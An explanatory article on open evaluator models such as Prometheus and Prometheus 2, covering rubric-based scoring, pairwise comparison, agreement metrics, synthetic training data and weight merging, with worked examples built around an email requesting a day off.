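# Prometheus and other open evaluator models: scoring single answers against rubrics, and the accuracy gap to pairwise judges

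## What is an evaluator model, and how is its accuracy measured?

An evaluator model is a language model that grades the output of other language models. Given a question, it either scores a single answer or picks the better of two. Many papers call it a judge. Developers use evaluator models to rank chatbots and to check whether a change in training has helped. Much of the early work relied on GPT-4, a closed model that runs on OpenAI's servers. Prometheus, which researchers at South Korea's KAIST and several partners published in 2023, is an open alternative that anyone can download. It grades an answer against a rubric written by the user, which states a criterion and describes what earns each score, usually from 1 to 5.

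### Why language models grade long answers

An email or essay can't be graded with an answer key, as a multiple-choice exam can, because many different texts could be good answers. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an answer shares with a reference text, so they give low scores to good answers that use different words.

People can grade such texts, but slowly. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, treated human evaluation as the gold standard and used 58 expert labellers, most of them graduate students, to collect about 3,000 votes on six chatbots' answers to 80 questions. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, paid nine annotators $50 each to grade 45 answers over at least three hours, which is at least four minutes and a little over a dollar per answer. That is manageable for a single study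 but impractical for a team that wants thousands of grades after every training run.

GPT-4 could grade answers in place of people, but Kim and colleagues built Prometheus in response to the problems of relying on it. OpenAI does not disclose how GPT-4 works, so outside researchers cannot study or improve it as a grader, and a company with its own products to sell controls the evaluation. OpenAI also updates the model when it chooses, so scores from March and September may come from different versions, and nobody can rerun the earlier test. Grading 1,000 test items for four model variants across four sizes could cost over $2,000 at 2023 prices. Some developers would also rather not send their model's outputs to OpenAI. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) raised much the same concerns about opacity, cost and unannounced changes in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, which introduced Auto-J,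 another open evaluator.

The complaint about cost is partly about model size. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) replaced GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models. The panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo and matched human judgements more closely than GPT-4 did on three question-answering datasets. Two of the three models were closed, so the saving supports using small judges more than it supports using open ones.

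Part of the original case for open evaluators is now weaker. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) cites studies in which the strongest general models, without special training as judges, do about as well as reward models (models trained specifically to score answers). Researchers also still use closed judges. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) uses the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Specifying the version avoids unannounced updates, but only while OpenAI keeps that version available. A laboratory can keep its own copy of an open evaluator indefinitely, which now looks like the strongest of the original reasons to use one.

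### Three ways to grade an email

One rubric in Kim and colleagues' paper measures whether a text is "formal enough to send to my boss". A score of 1 means it reads like a text message to a friend, and a 5 means it is fit for any office. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for an email requesting Friday off, and it produces two drafts. Draft A opens with "Hey Sam" and announces that the writer won't be in on Friday. Draft B opens with "Dear Ms Lee" and asks for permission.

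Write *i* for the instruction, *y* for an answer, *e* for the rubric, *v* for the verbal feedback (the reasons that the evaluator writes before its decision) and *s* for the score. Single-answer scoring is then the function

score(*i*, *y*, *e*) → (*v*, *s*), with *s* in {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}.

The evaluator receives draft A alone, writes that the greeting is too casual and that the email should be phrased as a request instead of an announcement, and gives it a 2. In a separate call, it receives draft B alone and gives it a 4. Papers also call this method direct assessment, absolute grading or pointwise scoring. The five-point scale is only a convention. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, uses a scale from 1 to 9, with 1 as the best score, and the judge in *Conditional misalignment* returns a number from 0 to 100.

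Pairwise comparison puts both drafts into one call:

compare(*i*, *y*_A, *y*_B, *e*) → (*v*, *w*), with *w* in {A, B}.

Here *w* is the winner, and the feedback contrasts B, which asks, with A, which only informs. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this format in which the rubric contains only the criterion, without descriptions of the five levels, because the evaluator doesn't give a score. Zheng and colleagues also let the judge declare a draw. Swapping the order of the drafts can change the verdict, a weakness known as position bias.

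Scoring with a reference answer adds one more input, a model answer *y*\* that would earn the top score:

score(*i*, *y*, *e*, *y*\*) → (*v*, *s*).

The evaluator now reads draft A next to an email that deserves a 5, so it does not have to work out what a good request would look like. The reference answer is perhaps better seen as an optional addition, since an evaluator can also use one when comparing two drafts, though Zheng and colleagues list grading with a reference answer as a separate format.

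Single-answer scores can also show which of two drafts is better. If draft B gets a 4 and draft A gets a 2, B wins. This is a score-derived preference, and it exists only when the two scores differ. The same evaluator may prefer a different draft when it compares the two directly.

### Correlation for scores, accuracy for pairs

To test an evaluator, researchers need grades to check it against. For scores, the usual measure is a correlation between the evaluator's scores and the reference scores. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. With *h* for the human scores, *m* for the evaluator's, and a bar for the average:

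*r* = Σ(*h* − *h̄*)(*m* − *m̄*) / √( Σ(*h* − *h̄*)² × Σ(*m* − *m̄*)² )

It runs from −1 (perfect opposition) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect straight line). Rank correlations look only at the order. Spearman's is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Kendall's takes every possible pair of answers, subtracts the number that the evaluator puts in the wrong order from the number it puts in the right order, and divides by the number of pairs. (Variants of the formula adjust for ties.)

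For pairs of answers, accuracy is the share of pairs on which the evaluator picks the answer that people preferred. Random guessing gives about 50% accuracy if ties are not allowed.

The two kinds of number can't be compared directly, even though both are often around 0.6 or 60%. An invented example shows why. Five drafts of the Friday email have human scores from 1 to 5, and two evaluators also score them.

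| | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 | Draft 4 | Draft 5 | Pearson | Kendall | Accuracy over 10 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | | | |
| Evaluator P | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 70% |
| Evaluator Q | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 60% |

Each row averages 3, so the human scores deviate from the average by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and P's by 0, −1, −2, 1 and 2. The products of these deviations add up to 6 and the squares in each row add up to 10, so the correlation is 6/10, or 0.6. (Spearman's correlation is the same here because the scores are already ranks.) P reverses the order of the three weakest drafts, which puts three of the ten pairs in the wrong order. Q orders the other four drafts correctly but puts the worst one on top, which puts four pairs in the wrong order and reduces the correlation to 0.

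P's correlation of 0.6 and Q's accuracy of 60% are not directly comparable, and P beats Q on every measure in the table. One reason is that the scales have different zero points, since pure guessing earns a correlation of about 0 but an accuracy of about 50%. Kendall's correlation can be converted to accuracy if there are no ties and both numbers cover the same pairs. Accuracy then equals (1 + Kendall)/2, so a Kendall correlation of 0.6 would mean an accuracy of 80%. In practice, researchers compute correlations over answers to many different prompts and accuracy over two answers to one prompt, and no formula connects the two results. Finding out whether scoring or comparing is more accurate requires turning the scores into score-derived preferences, then counting how many preferences each method gets right on the same pairs.

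The size of a correlation also depends on which coefficient is used. *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's scores with those of ten human labellers, and the same scores gave a Pearson correlation of 0.732, a Spearman correlation of 0.680 and a Kendall correlation of 0.541. For ROUGE-L, a word-overlap metric, the figures were 0.289, 0.333 and 0.240. A correlation is therefore hard to interpret if the coefficient isn't named. None of the three coefficients measures leniency, either. An evaluator that scores every draft exactly one point too high correlates perfectly with the human grader, but a developer who requires a minimum score of 4 would accept drafts that the human gave a 3.

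When an evaluator gives labels, such as "harmful" or "harmless", researchers often report percentage agreement or Cohen's kappa. As Verga and colleagues explain, kappa corrects for agreement by chance: κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If nine answers in ten are harmless, a judge that labels everything harmless agrees with people 90% of the time but has a kappa of zero. *Judging the Judges* (2024), which had judge models mark the work of nine other models, also found that even judges with over 90% agreement with people could be more than 10 points off in the overall scores they assigned.

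### Agreement with people, agreement with another model

All of these measures compare an evaluator's grades with reference grades. Because human grades are expensive, many tests use another model's grades as the reference, usually GPT-4's. A high score against GPT-4's grades shows that the evaluator imitates GPT-4 well, including its mistakes. This matters for Prometheus because it was trained on feedback written by GPT-4.

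An evaluator's agreement with GPT-4 can differ from its agreement with people, so we can't infer one from the other. In the 2024 paper by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, had a Pearson correlation of 0.736 with each other on the FLASK test set. Their correlations with human graders were lower, at 0.679 for GPT-4 and 0.573 for Claude. This doesn't prove that the models share a bias, because noise in the human grades would also lower those correlations. Ye and colleagues saw their labellers drift towards middle scores, and warn that labellers tire on technical items.

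Human judgments are an imperfect standard for evaluators because people disagree. Zheng and colleagues found that two human experts picked the same winner in 81% of cases when both named one, and that GPT-4 and an expert did so in 85%. With draws included, the figures fell to 63% and 66%, against 33% for guessing. Matching individual people 100% of the time is therefore not a sensible target for an evaluator. Readers need to know how well the humans agree with each other as well as how well the evaluator agrees with them. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* reports both for 320 outputs, with a kappa of 0.871 between judge and humans and 0.924 between the human annotators.

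Overall win rates don't show how often a model judge and human annotators choose the same answer. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) uses a model judge both to compare answers and to score them, and its researchers hired 162 people to check the comparisons. The majority of annotators preferred the new model in 85.3% of comparisons, and the judge chose it in 91.3%. The six-point gap suggests a mild bias, as the paper acknowledges. If both had to pick a winner every time, these win rates would be consistent with any level of agreement from about 77% to 94%.

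### The test sets

Six test sets recur in the research on Prometheus and its rivals. The first four supply scores, and the last two supply pairs.

- MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics; the Prometheus papers check scores on it against other models' grades, and also use a companion set of human verdicts on pairs of answers.
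- Vicuna Bench has 80 questions that GPT-4 generated for LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the announcement of an early open chatbot, and here too the reference scores come from models.
- FLASK has 1,740 items with rubrics for twelve skills, among them factuality and conciseness, and on 200 of these items human graders gave scores as well.
- Feedback Bench is Prometheus's in-domain test, which means that its makers built it in the same way as the training data: GPT-4 wrote each answer to order, to merit a given score, and that intended score counts as the correct one.
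- HHH Alignment has 221 pairs with human preferences, mostly on whether an answer is helpful, honest or harmless, three aims that *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) set for AI assistants.
- Auto-J Eval, from Li and colleagues, has 24 pairs for each of 58 scenarios, or 1,392 in all, with human labels that include 373 draws, and it is the in-domain test for Auto-J.

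## How does Prometheus score one answer against a rubric?

Prometheus is a version of Llama-2-Chat, an open chat model from Meta. It writes its feedback and score the same way any chat model writes a reply. It learned to grade through extra training on the Feedback Collection, a set of 100,000 graded answers. Kim and colleagues wrote the first 50 rubrics for the set, and GPT-4 generated the rest.

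### Building the Feedback Collection

Each member of the team wrote rubrics for qualities they considered important in a language model's output, 50 in total. To reach 1,000, the team repeatedly showed GPT-4 four of these rubrics, picked at random, and asked it to write another. GPT-4 also paraphrased the new rubrics so that Prometheus would train on similar criteria in different words. The final criteria share few words with each other, which suggests that GPT-4 did not simply repeat itself.

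GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions for each rubric, or 20,000 in all, each with a reference answer that would earn a 5. Each instruction had to suit its rubric, since it makes little sense to grade a maths solution on whether it is formal enough for a boss. The instructions also had to sound like requests from an ordinary user and not mention the rubric.

Finally, GPT-4 wrote five more answers to each instruction, one for each score from 1 to 5, with matching feedback. This produced 100,000 answers, 20,000 for each score. The team split the work into stages because when GPT-4 generated everything at once, its answers and feedback hardly differed from one score to the next.

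Later projects have reused this method. For *M-Prometheus*, a multilingual successor, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) started from the same 1,000 rubrics and again had a model write one answer for each score, but they used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4.

The Feedback Collection deliberately has the same number of answers for each score, so a model that always gives the same score is right only 20% of the time. If 80% of the training answers deserved a 5, a model could be right 80% of the time by always giving a 5. Real data can be this lopsided. Kim and colleagues found an extreme skew towards 5 in FLASK's scores for real chatbots' answers.

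Balancing the training scores may make Prometheus too harsh on ordinary answers. In the Feedback Collection, 60% of the answers deserve a 3 or less, but real chatbots don't produce terrible and excellent answers in equal numbers. Annotators who preferred GPT-4's feedback to Prometheus's mostly said that Prometheus was too critical, though Kim and colleagues attribute this to its specialisation in grading. Balancing may also be unnecessary. In *SedarEval*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an evaluator on real models' answers without balancing the scores, and its scores still had nearly the same distribution as human ones. They used a separate rubric for each question, which may have helped.

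The team also kept the training answers similar in length. Earlier studies had found that model judges favour long answers, and Prometheus could have learned to do the same if the better training answers had been longer. GPT-4 therefore had to write each answer with the same number of sentences as the reference answer, and most answers were around 200 tokens (words or parts of words) long, whatever their score. In later tests, Prometheus did not favour longer answers, but none of those tests included answers padded to raise their scores. The sentence rule also works poorly for rubrics on brevity, because a long-winded answer can't have more sentences than a concise one.

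### Answers written to earn a score

In the Feedback Collection, each score was chosen before the answer was written. GPT-4 was prompted to write an answer that would get, say, a 2, along with feedback explaining why it deserved a 2. No person or model then graded the finished answer, so the label records the quality GPT-4 was aiming for and is correct only if the answer has that quality.

GPT-4 also wrote the answers in Feedback Bench, the in-domain test, to match intended scores. But when the same version of GPT-4 later scored those answers without knowing the intended scores, its scores correlated with them at only about 0.74. Prometheus 13B, the larger of the two Prometheus models, reached 0.86.

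Kim and colleagues point out that Prometheus naturally does well because it trained on this kind of data. It even beats GPT-4, which wrote the answers. Random variation in GPT-4's scores probably explains only part of this, since two rounds of its scores on Vicuna Bench had a correlation of 0.925. More likely, the answers contain clues to the intended score that GPT-4 doesn't use when grading, and Prometheus has learned to spot them.

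The team also trained a version of the smaller model, Prometheus 7B, without any rubrics. On Feedback Bench items whose rubrics were not in the training data, its scores had a correlation of 0.745 with the intended ones, about the same as GPT-4 achieved with the rubrics. It could often distinguish a 2 from a 4 without the criterion. It did have the reference answer, so it may have learned to measure how far an answer falls short of it.

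One clue may be that the flaws are too neat. In an example from the paper, GPT-4 explains photosynthesis to a middle-school student and gives its own explanation a 3 for clarity to non-experts. The explanation mentions a "biochemical reaction", chloroplasts and the formula for glucose, whereas the reference answer compares plants to little chefs. The flaw is obvious and concerns exactly what the rubric measures. A real chatbot's answer may have several smaller problems, some of them unrelated to the rubric.

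*Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) found this kind of neatness in simulated student errors. Two types of bug made up 68% of the model's errors, while 28% of the students' programs fell outside the study's named categories. Annotators still mistook 84% of the model's faulty programs for students' work and rated the model's programs as more plausible than those by real students.

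Simulated errors may also be easier to grade than real ones. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 exam answers from high-school students and had language models write 224 imitations. Human experts graded both sets. Measured against the experts' grades, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a mean squared error of 1.24 on the imitations and 2.96 on the students' answers. The three other judges also did worse on the students' answers, although DeepSeek-V3.2 did badly on both sets. Neither study trained an evaluator, so neither shows that training on simulated errors makes one worse.

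*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to answering that question. They trained a pairwise judge on pairs in which one answer was deliberately worse. The model they started from scored 75.4% on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs. Accuracy rose to 80.7% when they made the worse answers by simply asking a model for a bad answer. It rose to 83.8% when they instead asked for a good answer to a slightly different instruction, which makes a bad answer to the original one. Judges do seem to learn a good deal from deliberately flawed answers, but how those answers are made matters. Fan and colleagues instead collected answers from about a dozen real models, because they feared that an evaluator trained on synthetic answers would be biased.

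### The prompt and a worked example

The prompt begins with general directions: write detailed feedback based strictly on the rubric, then give a whole number from 1 to 5, and add nothing else. Four parts follow in a fixed order:

1. the instruction
2. the answer to grade
3. the reference answer
4. the rubric, with its criterion and a description of each score

The prompt ends with "Feedback:", and the model then writes its feedback, the marker `[RESULT]`, and the score. The marker makes the score easy for a program to find, and Kim and colleagues found that the output could degenerate without such a phrase. In the model card, KAIST AI, the group that released Prometheus, advises users to put the whole prompt in Llama-2's chat format, with a short system message describing the model as a fair evaluator. Without this format, the model may behave unexpectedly.

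The table shows a complete example, using the casual request for Friday off. All of the text is invented.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Write a short email to my manager, Sam Lee, asking for Friday off. |
| Answer to grade | Hey Sam, just a heads-up that I won't be in on Friday. Got some stuff to sort out. Cheers, Alex |
| Reference answer | Dear Ms Lee, I would like to request a day of leave this Friday to deal with a family matter. I will finish the sales report on Thursday, and Priya has agreed to take my calls. Please let me know if this is possible. Kind regards, Alex |
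| Criterion | Is the email formal enough to send to a manager? |
| Score 1 | The email reads like a text message to a friend. |
| Score 2 | The email is mostly casual but has some features of a work email. |
| Score 3 | The email mixes casual and professional language. |
| Score 4 | The email is professional apart from one or two casual phrases. |
| Score 5 | The email is professional throughout. |
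| Output | The email has a greeting and a sign-off, as a work email should. However, "Hey Sam", "stuff" and "Cheers" are too casual for a manager. The writer also announces the absence, whereas the reference answer politely asks for leave. So the overall score is 2. `[RESULT]` 2 |

The greeting and sign-off lift the email above a 1, and the casual wording throughout keeps it below a 3. The score applies only to this criterion, so the same email might get a 5 on a rubric about brevity.

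GPT-4 had to end its feedback for the training data with the words "So the overall score is" and the number, and Prometheus often does the same. By the time Prometheus reaches the marker, it has usually already stated the score and only has to copy it. It decides the score earlier, while writing its criticisms.

That decision can vary from run to run. Kim and colleagues ran Prometheus at a temperature of 1.0, which makes the model choose its words partly at random, so the email might get a 2 in one run and a 3 in the next. At a temperature of 0, which removes the randomness, evaluators did not write meaningful feedback. Users can benefit from the variation by averaging several scores. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o nearly the same prompt. The average of five sampled scores correlated with human scores at 0.666, compared with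 0.635 for a single score without randomness. An average can also fall between whole numbers, such as 2.4 or 2.6, while a single score can't.

### Fine-tuning Llama-2-Chat

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Llama-2-Chat, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each training example consists of a prompt *x*, like the one above, and a target *z*, which is GPT-4's feedback followed by the marker and the intended score. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss

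*L*(θ) = −Σₜ log *p*_θ(*z*ₜ | *x*, *z*₁, …, *z*ₜ₋₁)

Here *z*ₜ is the *t*-th token of the target, and *p*_θ is the probability the model assigns to it given the prompt and the earlier target tokens. The loss falls as the model gets better at predicting what GPT-4 wrote.

The loss covers only the target, so the model reads the instruction, the answer and the rubric but isn't trained to predict them. When the team included the prompt in the loss, the model graded poorly. The paper doesn't explain why, but the prompt is much longer than the feedback, so the model would have spent most of its training learning to write instructions and answers, including answers meant to deserve a score of 1.

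Each training target is a paragraph of criticism followed by a one-digit score, so Prometheus mostly learns to write criticism the way GPT-4 does, and learns to score as a small part of the same task.

The training needed only eight A100 graphics processors, which many university groups could afford to rent. It also fixed the format of the scores. The original Llama-2-Chat rarely gave its score in the requested format, so the team had to write rules to catch phrases such as "Score: 4 out of 5". Adding worked examples to the prompt might have helped, but many prompts were already too long.

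Prometheus has an open-source licence, Apache 2.0, but KAIST AI notes that OpenAI's terms of use also apply because an OpenAI model generated the training data.

### How much the rubric and the feedback help

To find out which parts of the recipe matter, Kim and colleagues retrained Prometheus 7B with one part missing. The table gives Pearson correlations with GPT-4's own grades on Vicuna Bench and with the intended scores on Feedback Bench.

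| Version of Prometheus 7B | Vicuna Bench | Feedback Bench, rubrics seen in training | Feedback Bench, new rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.457 | 0.860 | 0.847 |
| Without the rubric | 0.355 | 0.837 | 0.745 |
| Without feedback (score only) | 0.413 | 0.668 | 0.673 |

The rubric hardly matters when the model has already seen it in training. GPT-4 wrote each instruction to suit its rubric, so the model can probably guess the criterion from the instruction. On new rubrics and on Vicuna Bench, removing the rubric lowers the correlation by about 0.10. (Removing the reference answer did slightly more damage on Vicuna Bench.)

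Feedback, by contrast, matters more on Feedback Bench. Training without it lowers the correlation by 0.17 to 0.19 there but by only 0.044 on Vicuna Bench. This may be because GPT-4 wrote each training answer together with its feedback, so the feedback identifies the flaw that GPT-4 planted. Learning to write such feedback would then be especially useful on Feedback Bench, where the answers also contain planted flaws.

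The drop on Vicuna Bench is small enough that it could be noise, since the benchmark has only 80 questions. Changing the starting model had a similar effect. Prometheus reached only 0.404 when the team started from the base Llama-2, which lacks the chat version's extra training, and 0.470 with Code Llama, a version for programming.

All of these figures measure agreement with GPT-4. Yamauchi and colleagues ran a similar test against human scores, using newer models that weren't specially trained as evaluators. Removing the criteria lowered the correlation from 0.666 to 0.591 for GPT-4o and from 0.641 to 0.555 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The rubric therefore helps stronger models too, and it improves agreement with people as well as with GPT-4. Describing only scores 1 and 5 worked at least as well as describing all five, so users may not need to define the scores in between.

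In their test, feedback made almost no difference when the prompt included the criteria and a reference answer. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.666 when it wrote feedback first and 0.664 when it gave only a score. Without either aid, feedback raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487. This is consistent with the Prometheus result, because GPT-4o could already grade, whereas Llama-2-Chat had to learn from the feedback. It suggests that users who only want a score can skip the feedback if they have a strong model and a good rubric.

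Feedback also lets a person check the grade, and sometimes it shows that the grade is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot had to write a C++ program that counts how often a given word appears in a file. The program overwrites that word with each new word it reads, so it counts every word in the file. Prometheus gave the program a 5 and wrote that it was correct and handled errors well. That feedback shows the user that Prometheus missed the bug, which the score alone would not show. GPT-4 found the bug but still gave the program a 3.

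### Training on 12 rubrics instead of 1,000

To test whether an evaluator needs to see a thousand rubrics, Kim and colleagues trained another Llama-2-Chat 13B on FLASK, which has only 12 broad ones. They set aside some of the FLASK instructions for testing and balanced the scores in the rest, which left 30,000 training examples. The table gives Pearson correlations with the intended scores on Feedback Bench and with GPT-4's scores on the other tests.

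| Test | Llama-2-Chat 13B | Trained on 12 rubrics | Prometheus 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback Bench, new rubrics | 0.450 | 0.454 | 0.860 |
| Vicuna Bench | 0.211 | 0.307 | 0.466 |
| MT-Bench | −0.020 | 0.417 | 0.473 |
| FLASK | 0.265 | 0.517 | 0.467 |

The 12-rubric model beat Prometheus on FLASK, where it had trained on the same rubrics and kind of instructions. Kim and colleagues conclude that training on data from the target task may be the best choice for anyone who needs an evaluator for only that task and has the resources to build the dataset. But the 12-rubric model's advantage on FLASK depends on the measure. The two models ranked answers about equally well. Their Kendall correlations were 0.349 and 0.345, and Prometheus was slightly ahead on Spearman's, at 0.455 to 0.451.

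Prometheus was ahead on the other three tests, with its largest lead on Feedback Bench, its own in-domain test. Its lead on Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench is better evidence that a variety of rubrics helps, because neither model had trained on data from those benchmarks. But Prometheus also had more than three times as many training examples, and GPT-4 wrote its training answers specifically for the dataset, whereas those in FLASK were collected from 15 models. A cleaner experiment would vary only the number of rubrics.

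Training on only 12 rubrics may even make the model a worse judge. When Kim and colleagues turned scores into preferences on HHH Alignment, the model trained on 12 rubrics agreed with people on 67.4% of the pairs, compared with 73.8% for the original Llama-2-Chat 13B and 79.2% for Prometheus.

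## How does Prometheus 2 learn both to score and to compare?

The first Prometheus can only score, so it can choose between two drafts only when their scores differ. For *Prometheus 2*, Kim and colleagues wanted one open model that could both score and compare. They trained two copies of the same chat model, one for each task, and then averaged their parameters. The two versions, 7B and 8x7B, start from Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-Instruct and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. Mixtral is the larger model, but it uses only some of its parameters for each token.

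### Turning five scored answers into ten pairs

The scoring copy trained on the Feedback Collection, as the first Prometheus had. The comparing copy needed pairs of answers, each with a criterion and written feedback. Popular preference datasets such as HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback have neither, so the team built pairs from the Feedback Collection. Each of its 20,000 instructions has five answers, which make 10 pairs, and the team named the resulting 200,000 pairs the Preference Collection. The better answer comes first in half of the pairs, so a model gains nothing by always choosing the first.

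In each pair, the answer with the higher intended score is labeled the better one. If the instruction asks for an email requesting Friday off, the draft that GPT-4 wrote to earn a 4 is labeled better than the one it wrote to earn a 2, although nobody has compared the two. Some of these labels are probably wrong. Four of the ten pairs are only one point apart, and GPT-4's later scores did not always match the intended ones, so some answers written to earn a 4 may be no better than the ones written to earn a 3.

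GPT-4 then received every pair with the better answer marked and wrote new feedback explaining why it was better. It had to describe what the answers had in common and where they differed, without first reviewing each one separately, and give the verdict last. It also received the reference answer but was not allowed to mention it. For the two emails, GPT-4 might write that both give the date but only one asks for permission, so that one is better.

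Five annotators checked 200 samples. The feedback matched the verdict in 99.5% of them and addressed the criterion in 98.5%. In 88%, the annotators found the new feedback more critical than the two single-answer feedbacks pasted together, which suggests that comparing the answers adds something to the feedback. In these three checks, the annotators did not assess whether the verdict was right.

For comparing, the rubric contains only the criterion, without the descriptions of each score, so users need a different prompt for each task. The descriptions might still help with comparing, since they spell out what the criterion means, but the paper doesn't test this. The team's Hugging Face model card for the smaller version, *prometheus-eval/prometheus-7b-v2.0*, provides both prompts. Both have a place for a reference answer, although the paper's tests on pairs left it out.

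### Averaging two models

Kim and colleagues could have trained one model on both datasets, which they call joint training. Instead, they used weight merging, which combines the parameters of two trained models. Its simplest form is a weighted average:

θ_merged = α × θ_score + (1 − α) × θ_compare

Here θ_score and θ_compare are the parameters of the two trained copies, and α is the weight given to the scoring copy. Averaging makes sense only because both copies started from the same model, so each parameter still has much the same function in both. The merged model is the same size as each copy and needs no further training.

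The table shows an invented model with just two parameters.

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| After training to score | 0.70 | −0.30 |
| After training to compare | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| Linear merge, α = 0.5 | 0.65 | −0.35 |
| Linear merge, α = 0.3 | 0.63 | −0.37 |
| One possible DARE merge | 0.70 | −0.40 |

With α at 0.5, the first parameter is 0.65, halfway between 0.70 and 0.60. With α at 0.3, it is 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.63, which is closer to the comparing copy's value of 0.60.

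DARE, the method in the last row, randomly discards some of the changes that training made to each copy, enlarges the rest to compensate, and adds the combined result to the starting model. Training to score changed the two parameters by +0.20 and −0.10, and training to compare changed them by +0.10 and −0.20. Suppose DARE discards half of the changes, keeping the first from the scoring copy and the second from the comparing copy. It doubles them to +0.40 and −0.40. Each copy counts for half, so the merged model's parameters move by +0.20 and −0.20, to 0.70 and −0.40. The idea is that many of the changes are redundant, so a model can lose them without losing the skill. With billions of parameters, the effects of random selection largely average out.

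Kim and colleagues tried six merging methods on the 7B model. The choice hardly affected comparing, where average accuracy on four tests ranged from 77.4% to 78.9%. It mattered more for scoring, where the average correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.66. Task arithmetic was the best method for comparing but the worst for scoring. (The paper's formula for task arithmetic simplifies to the linear formula above, yet the two methods gave different results, so the team must have used different coefficients from the printed ones.) DARE-Linear, a version of DARE, had the best overall average, and the team adopted it for both sizes. They lacked the computing power to repeat the search for Mixtral. They also chose the method on the same benchmarks they used for the final results, which probably inflates those results slightly.

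### Which merge is in the 7B download?

The paper's text gives DARE-Linear as the merging method for the 7B model, but its table of training settings lists a linear merge with α at 0.5. The main results exactly match the DARE-Linear row of the merging experiment, so the published figures come from a DARE-Linear model.

The model that people download is probably a different one. The model card mentions only "weight merging" and doesn't name a method. However, the file list of prometheus-eval's *prometheus-7b-v2.0* dates the weights to around the beginning of 2024, with no replacement since. That is before the paper's first version, which used a linear merge for the 7B model. The Hugging Face user chargoddard, in *prometheus-2-llama-3-8b*, repeated the recipe with Meta's Llama 3 8B and likewise described the paper's method as a linear merge at equal weight. (The page gives no test results,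 so it can't show whether the recipe works as well on Llama 3.)

The difference is small on average but can matter on a single test. On HHH Alignment, the linear model matched human judgments on 78.7% of the pairs and the DARE-Linear model on 74.7%, a gap of nine pairs out of 221. On MT-Bench's human verdicts, DARE-Linear scored higher, at 70.8% to 67.3%. Anyone reproducing the paper's results with the downloaded model should expect gaps of this size.

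### Separate, joint and merged training

To test whether merging helps, the team trained each starting model in several ways. The table gives two averages for each. The scoring average is the Pearson correlation with GPT-4's scores on Vicuna Bench, MT-Bench and FLASK. The comparing average is the accuracy in matching human preferences on HHH Alignment, MT-Bench's human verdicts and Auto-J Eval, with ties excluded.

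| Training | Scoring, Mistral 7B | Scoring, Mixtral | Comparing, Mistral 7B | Comparing, Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 0.541 | 64.1% | 74.1% |
| Scoring only | 0.539 | 0.625 | 64.8% | 64.4% |
| Pairs only | – | – | 72.6% | 75.4% |
| Joint | 0.485 | 0.595 | 73.1% | 75.3% |
| Merged | 0.624 | 0.670 | 73.5% | 79.2% |

(For untrained Mixtral, the paper prints an average accuracy of 74.6%, but its three results average 74.1%.)

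Merging has the best result in every column. Its lead in scoring is large for both models. In comparing, it leads the next best method by nearly four points for Mixtral but only 0.4 points for Mistral 7B. The 0.4-point lead is too small to count as a win, because the team ran the pairwise tests only once and a single pair in HHH Alignment is worth almost half a point. For Mistral 7B, any training that includes pairs seems to work about equally well for comparing.

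One number behind these averages is doubtful. The merged Mistral model's correlation on FLASK is 0.659 in this experiment but 0.617 in the paper's main results. The larger model's figure is also 0.659, so this may be a copying error. But the untrained models' FLASK figures also differ between the two tables (0.480 and 0.448 for Mistral 7B), so some numbers may come from different runs. Using 0.617 would lower the merged model's average from 0.624 to 0.610, still well above the 0.539 for training on scoring only.

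The comparison results in the scoring-only row need careful interpretation. Mixtral's accuracy at comparing answers falls from 74.1% without training to 64.4% after training on scoring. On MT-Bench's human verdicts, it falls from 71.4% to 53.1%, close to guessing. It looks as if learning to score ruined the model's ability to compare.

More likely, these models scored each answer separately, and the higher score decided the preference. The paper doesn't state which prompt they received on the pairwise tests, but it describes this method elsewhere. The table has no scoring results for the pairs-only models, which fits this explanation. If each model used only the format it had learned, scores could be turned into a preference, but a verdict of "A" couldn't be turned into a score from 1 to 5. The merged models also lose accuracy on these tests when they score the answers separately.

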